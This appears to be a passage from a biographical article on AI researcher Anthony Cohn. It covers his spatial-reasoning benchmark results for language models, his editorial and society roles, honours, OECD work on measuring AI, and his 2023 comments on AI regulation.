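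The cost of running these tests is a constraint. One run of o1 on QSTRBench cost $560. Microsoft Research provided cloud computing for the OpenAI models and Google DeepMind gave credits for some of the Gemini tests, so two companies with models in the test helped to fund it. The responses are published, which gives some protection against bias because outsiders can check the marking. The other funders were the Alan Turing Institute, two British research councils and Tongji University. The Turing's defence and security programme, which has a partnership with the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had supported the 2023 test of ChatGPT-4 and the 2024 papers on StepGame and compass directions.

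### Reasoning or recall

An extended version of QSTRBench, with 14,372 questions, changes how the prompt presents the relations. In some questions the relations have invented names such as "asharge" and "extrave", which Cohn and Blackwell generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*. These names disguise the relations much better than an X does. Because of the cost, they ran the extended version only on o1.

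Renaming the relations generally made little difference to o1's accuracy, and on RCC-22 it did best with the invented names. So o1 was not simply looking up answers under familiar names. But its mistakes changed with the names, which would not happen if it were applying the same rules each time.

For RCC-8, Cohn and Blackwell also changed the definitions:

| What the prompt gave o1 | Accuracy on RCC-8 |
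|---|---|
| The name RCC-8 and no definitions | 0.81 |
| English definitions attached to the wrong RCC-8 names | 0.80 |
| Logical formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting code | 0.65 |
| Diagrams made of letters, with invented names | 0.53 |

Without any definitions, o1 still scored 0.81, so it must have relied on what it had learned in training. With the names swapped, so that "EC" meant "equal" for example, the usual table would have given wrong answers, so o1 must have used the definitions in the prompt to score 0.80. But this doesn't prove that it reasoned from them. As Cohn and Blackwell point out, o1 may have matched the familiar wording of a definition to the relation it had already learned.

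The diagrams removed both the familiar names and the familiar wording, and the score fell to 0.53. This suggests that o1 depended partly on its training. It could also mean that o1 was bad at reading diagrams made of letters, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

Nobody had published the conceptual neighbourhood of RCC-22 before, so Cohn and Blackwell worked it out with a short program, and no model could have memorised it. On its high setting, GPT-5.2 never gave the right neighbours for 16 of the 22 relations. These questions are also hard in themselves, because some relations have more than ten neighbours and omitting one makes the answer wrong. Together, the results suggest that the models mix recall and reasoning, and that their reasoning becomes less reliable as the material becomes less familiar.

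The benchmark probably somewhat overstates how well the models would do on unfamiliar material, because Cohn and Blackwell chose well-known calculi, which are the most likely to be in the training data. They also used only one English wording for each style of description, so the results don't show how well the models would handle paraphrases.

### Diagrams and newer models

People often solve such problems by drawing them. In *RCC-8 as a Benchmark for Diagrammatic Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, a paper for the COSIT conference on spatial information, Blackwell and Cohn (2026) tested whether AI models can do the same. The best models that accept images could usually recognise the eight relations, and they did better with squares and circles than with triangles and blobs. They had trouble when the answer depended on whether two edges exactly touch, which is all that separates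 DC from EC and TPP from NTPP.

Image and video generators struggled to draw the relations accurately. Models did better when they produced SVG, a text format that describes a picture using coordinates for each shape. The best language models answered composition questions "remarkably well", but there was little evidence that telling them to reason with diagrams helped.

All the models in QSTRBench date from 2025 or earlier, so 0.92 doesn't measure what the best models could do in late 2026. On the *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, which the computer-vision company Roboflow updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol at high reasoning effort both score about 94%. That benchmark tests general reasoning about images, so it doesn't show whether these models can tell touching edges from nearly touching ones or handle RCC-22. Given how fast scores rose between 2024 and 2025, they would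 probably beat 0.92 on QSTRBench.

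## Editorial work, society offices, honours and views on AI policy

Cohn has been an editor for two journals and a publishing house and has led four AI societies. He has advised the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on how to measure what AI systems can do. In 2023 he commented publicly on how governments should regulate AI.

### Journals and publishing

Cohn's longest editorial post is at *Spatial Cognition and Computation*, an interdisciplinary journal. He joined its editorial board in 1998 and has been co-editor-in-chief since 2003.

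He held the same post at *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, for two four-year terms from 2007 to 2014. He helped to set up a sponsorship scheme there, which by 2015 was giving more than $250,000 a year to the international AI community, according to the University of Leeds. He also negotiated an agreement with the publisher, Elsevier, that let anyone read the journal's articles with a free account. Readers outside subscribing institutions would normally have had to pay.

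In 2004 Cohn became editor-in-chief of AAAI Press, the publishing arm of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international society based in the United States. He left the post in 2016 according to his CV, but in 2014 according to his University of Leeds profile. He later became chair of AAAI's Publications Committee, and AAAI's officers page lists him in that role. AAAI publishes *AI Magazine* and the proceedings of its conferences, and sets rules for their authors.

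### Society offices

AI researchers often publish at conferences first, as Cohn and his colleagues did with the Region Connection Calculus in 1992. The societies that run the conferences therefore have a good deal of influence over what the field reads. Cohn has led four of them:

| Society | What it does | Cohn's main offices |
|---|---|---|
| AISB, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour | Represents AI researchers in Britain and holds conferences | Treasurer 1986–88, vice-chairman 1989–91, chairman 1992–94 |
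| ECCAI, now EurAI | Brings together Europe's national AI societies and oversees the European Conference on AI | Treasurer 1988–90, chairman 1990–92 |
| KR Inc | Runs the KR conference on knowledge representation | President 2000–02, director 2000–23 |
| IJCAI | Runs the International Joint Conference on AI, which began in 1969 | Trustee 1999–2006, president 2003–05 |

He was Head of the School of Computing at Leeds for the whole of his KR Inc presidency and part of his IJCAI one.

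Cohn also organised several of the conferences. As programme chair of the 1994 European conference in Amsterdam, he ran the selection of papers and edited the 832 pages of proceedings. He was programme co-chair of the KR conference in 1998 and its conference chair in 2000, and he chaired the 2003 IJCAI conference in Acapulco. Since 2019 he has chaired the steering committee of the Spatial Cognition conferences.

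Cohn sat on the computer science panel of the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the British exercise that grades university research and helps decide how much public money each university gets. For the next exercise, in 2021, he reviewed draft submissions for 17 universities. He also chaired the committee responsible for the British Computer Society's Lovelace and Needham awards.

### Honours

Four of Cohn's awards are for service to the field. AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2012, when he had been editing AAAI Press for eight years. He was the first recipient from outside North America and the first who had not been the association's president, according to the University of Leeds' *Leeds Professor receives major artificial intelligence award*. IJCAI gave him its Donald E. Walker Distinguished Service Award in 2015. The citation mentions his research as well as his presidencies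 and his work on *Artificial Intelligence*.

EurAI and KR Inc both gave Cohn service awards in 2024. KR Inc had made only one such award before, according to the University of Leeds' *Professor honoured with two awards for outstanding contributions to AI*. Cohn had led three of the four bodies that honoured him, so the awards are good evidence of how much he did for them but weaker evidence of how outsiders rate his research.

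Cohn received the 2021 Herbert A. Simon Prize for Advances in Cognitive Systems for his work on qualitative reasoning about space and time, computer vision and robotics, and systems that connect language with visual input. A vision project he co-led won the British Computer Society's Machine Intelligence prize in 2004.

Cohn became a founding fellow of EurAI in 1999 and is also a fellow of AAAI. The Royal Academy of Engineering elected him a fellow in 2015. According to the University of Leeds, the academy called his work on qualitative spatial reasoning "seminal in founding a field of research" and pointed to its impact on geographical information science, computer vision and robotics. The Learned Society of Wales elected him a fellow in 2024 (*Professor Anthony Cohn*). In 2020, he won a Microsoft Research competition for limericks about AI.

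### Measuring AI for the OECD

Cohn was interested in tests for AI systems long before ChatGPT. In 2009 he co-organised a symposium at Stanford on benchmarks for programs that reason about space and time, and in 2010 he co-organised a seminar on a shared library of test problems for such programs.

The OECD's project on AI and the future of skills compares AI with human abilities so that governments can judge the likely effects on work and education. Cohn contributed a chapter to the project's first volume, published in 2021. In *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022) reported that the OECD had approached them for the project.

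Thousands of AI tests existed, but there was no consistent way to compare them. In a later chapter for the OECD, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo proposed 18 features, or "facets", for judging any test. They borrowed the overall scheme from standards for educational and psychological testing. One facet is whether the test measures a general capability or only performance on a particular task. Another is whether the result also depends on skills the test was not meant to measure, as it does in Cohn's own later test with diagrams made of letters.

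Four students applied the facets to 36 tests. They judged that about a third of the tests also measured other skills, and that about 27% did not fairly represent what they were supposed to measure. Nearly all the tests used a fixed set of questions, which a developer can train a model on, and few adjusted the difficulty to the system being tested.

Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that people can apply the facets "relatively reliably", but the evidence is mixed. The students agreed on some facets, such as whether a test is meant for research and whether outside factors can interfere with it. But nearly all the tests had the same value on these facets, so students who picked the usual answer would have agreed too. The students disagreed on between a third and a half of the tests when judging whether a test measured a capability, represented its subject fairly or avoided testing other skills.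 These are the judgements a government would most need. The framework is probably more useful as a list of questions to ask about a test than as a way of grading it.

Cohn also helped to develop the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published on 3 June 2025. Their nine scales cover abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to a level that covers every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Experts decide the rating where no good test exists.

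The problem-solving scale is the closest to Cohn's subject. It was written by Patrick Kyllonen and Kenneth Forbus, who had doubted in the 1980s that programs could reason about space without numbers. In the OECD report, they found that language models could take in problems described in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but that the kinds of problem the models could handle were closer to level 1. They listed commonsense reasoning about physical objects in space among the remaining challenges.

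The OECD set these ratings in November 2024, so they do not reflect the 2025 models that did much better on Cohn's tests. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

In April 2023 Cohn and 15 other researchers published an article in *Science* on how developers should report test results. Ryan Burnell, the first author, also worked on Cohn's research staff that year. The researchers were concerned that an overall score can hide failures on rare cases. For example, a medical system that reads 950 ordinary scans correctly but misses a rare condition in all of the other 50 would score 95%, despite being useless to anyone who has the condition.

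The article recommends that researchers break down their results by type of case wherever possible and publish every recorded result, including failures. Cohn warned in the University of Leeds' *More transparency needed about merits of AI* that without this, people "could end up trusting a system when they shouldn't".

### The 2023 comment on AI regulation

Cohn set out his views on AI policy in October 2023 in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. In the speech, given ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI safety institute to examine what new systems could do, but said the government would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet fully understand.

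Cohn disagreed with waiting to regulate AI. He thought that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, were "certainly not imminent", but that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and misinformation were already a danger, with important elections due in 2024. Regulation would have to be international as well as national, and global agreements are hard to reach, so he wanted negotiations to begin at once. He accepted that getting regulation right was important, but thought this was "all the more reason to start now".

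This argument depends on how long agreement takes, so it should also persuade someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. It is weaker as a case for passing laws early, because a law written too soon may regulate the wrong things. Cohn suggested guidelines in the meantime. Even unenforceable guidelines would show developers what later rules were likely to require.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute answered Sunak more directly on the same page. He pointed out that the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive had rules for automated data processing long before modern AI. Lawmakers could decide which outcomes were unacceptable without understanding every system that might produce them.

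Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, found Sunak's caution "comforting". He agreed that fake news and fraud needed attention, but thought it premature to regulate for existential threats while researchers disagreed about them. That is compatible with much of what Cohn wrote, since Cohn's most pressing examples were deepfakes and misinformation. But Tayyar Madabushi was much more confident than Cohn that the models themselves were safe. In his research, he attributed their abilities to memory, skill with language and the capacity to pick up a task from a few examples. He found no sign of "emergent" reasoning, meaning reasoning that appears in larger models without anyone having programmed it. He concluded that people could use the models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities.

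His research was too narrow to support that conclusion. He argued that making models larger was unlikely to be enough to produce reasoning, and he may have been right. The large gains on Cohn's tests seem to come in large part from models that work through a problem at length. But models can become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, without growing larger, and a regulator has to allow for all the ways this can happen.

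Cohn also underestimated the models in 2023, but his case for early negotiation did not depend on that forecast. Faster progress strengthens it, because there is less time to reach an agreement.

Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham and a Turing Fellow, was more worried than either of them. She wanted safeguards long before anyone could be nearly sure superintelligence was close, and thought countries should start coordinating on extreme risks immediately. Cohn agreed on the timing, but the two might have wanted countries to discuss different things. Wheeler's concerns included AI-enabled biological attacks and openly released models, whose use nobody can track. She also expected a conflict between attracting industry and leading on safety, whereas Cohn thought regulation might stimulate innovation.

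Cohn and Wheeler both wanted more than voluntary testing by companies. Wheeler favoured compulsory outside evaluation before a model's release. Cohn welcomed the new institute and its promise to publish its evaluations, but he also called for research into certification. Certification is harder than testing because it requires deciding how reliable a system must be for a particular use, and then establishing that the system is that reliable. A single round of tests may not be enough to establish this, since in Cohn's later work even a leading model got some questions right in one run and wrong in another.

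He also urged the government to make sure AI expertise did not rest only with large international companies, both for economic reasons and "to help ensure AI safety". He did not say how. The point is sound, since outsiders without expertise cannot check what a company says about its own model. His recommendation also favoured institutions like the Alan Turing Institute, where Cohn was then leading work of this kind.

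Besides discussing risks, Cohn said in the comment that he expected AI to improve health care, transport, education and energy. He wanted governments to soften its effects on jobs, and he thought the public should treat an AI system as an assistant rather than an authority until it had been certified.

Cohn made his prediction about existential risk in October 2023, without giving a timescale or an argument for it. He did not discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His CV of April 2024 lists a 2023 television interview about the "alleged existential threat" from AI, which fits the scepticism of his comment.

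He also served for three years on the Royal Academy of Engineering's External Policy Committee. In 2023 the Alan Turing Institute sent evidence on language models to a House of Lords inquiry but did not list Cohn among the contributors, so the recommendations cannot be attributed to him.
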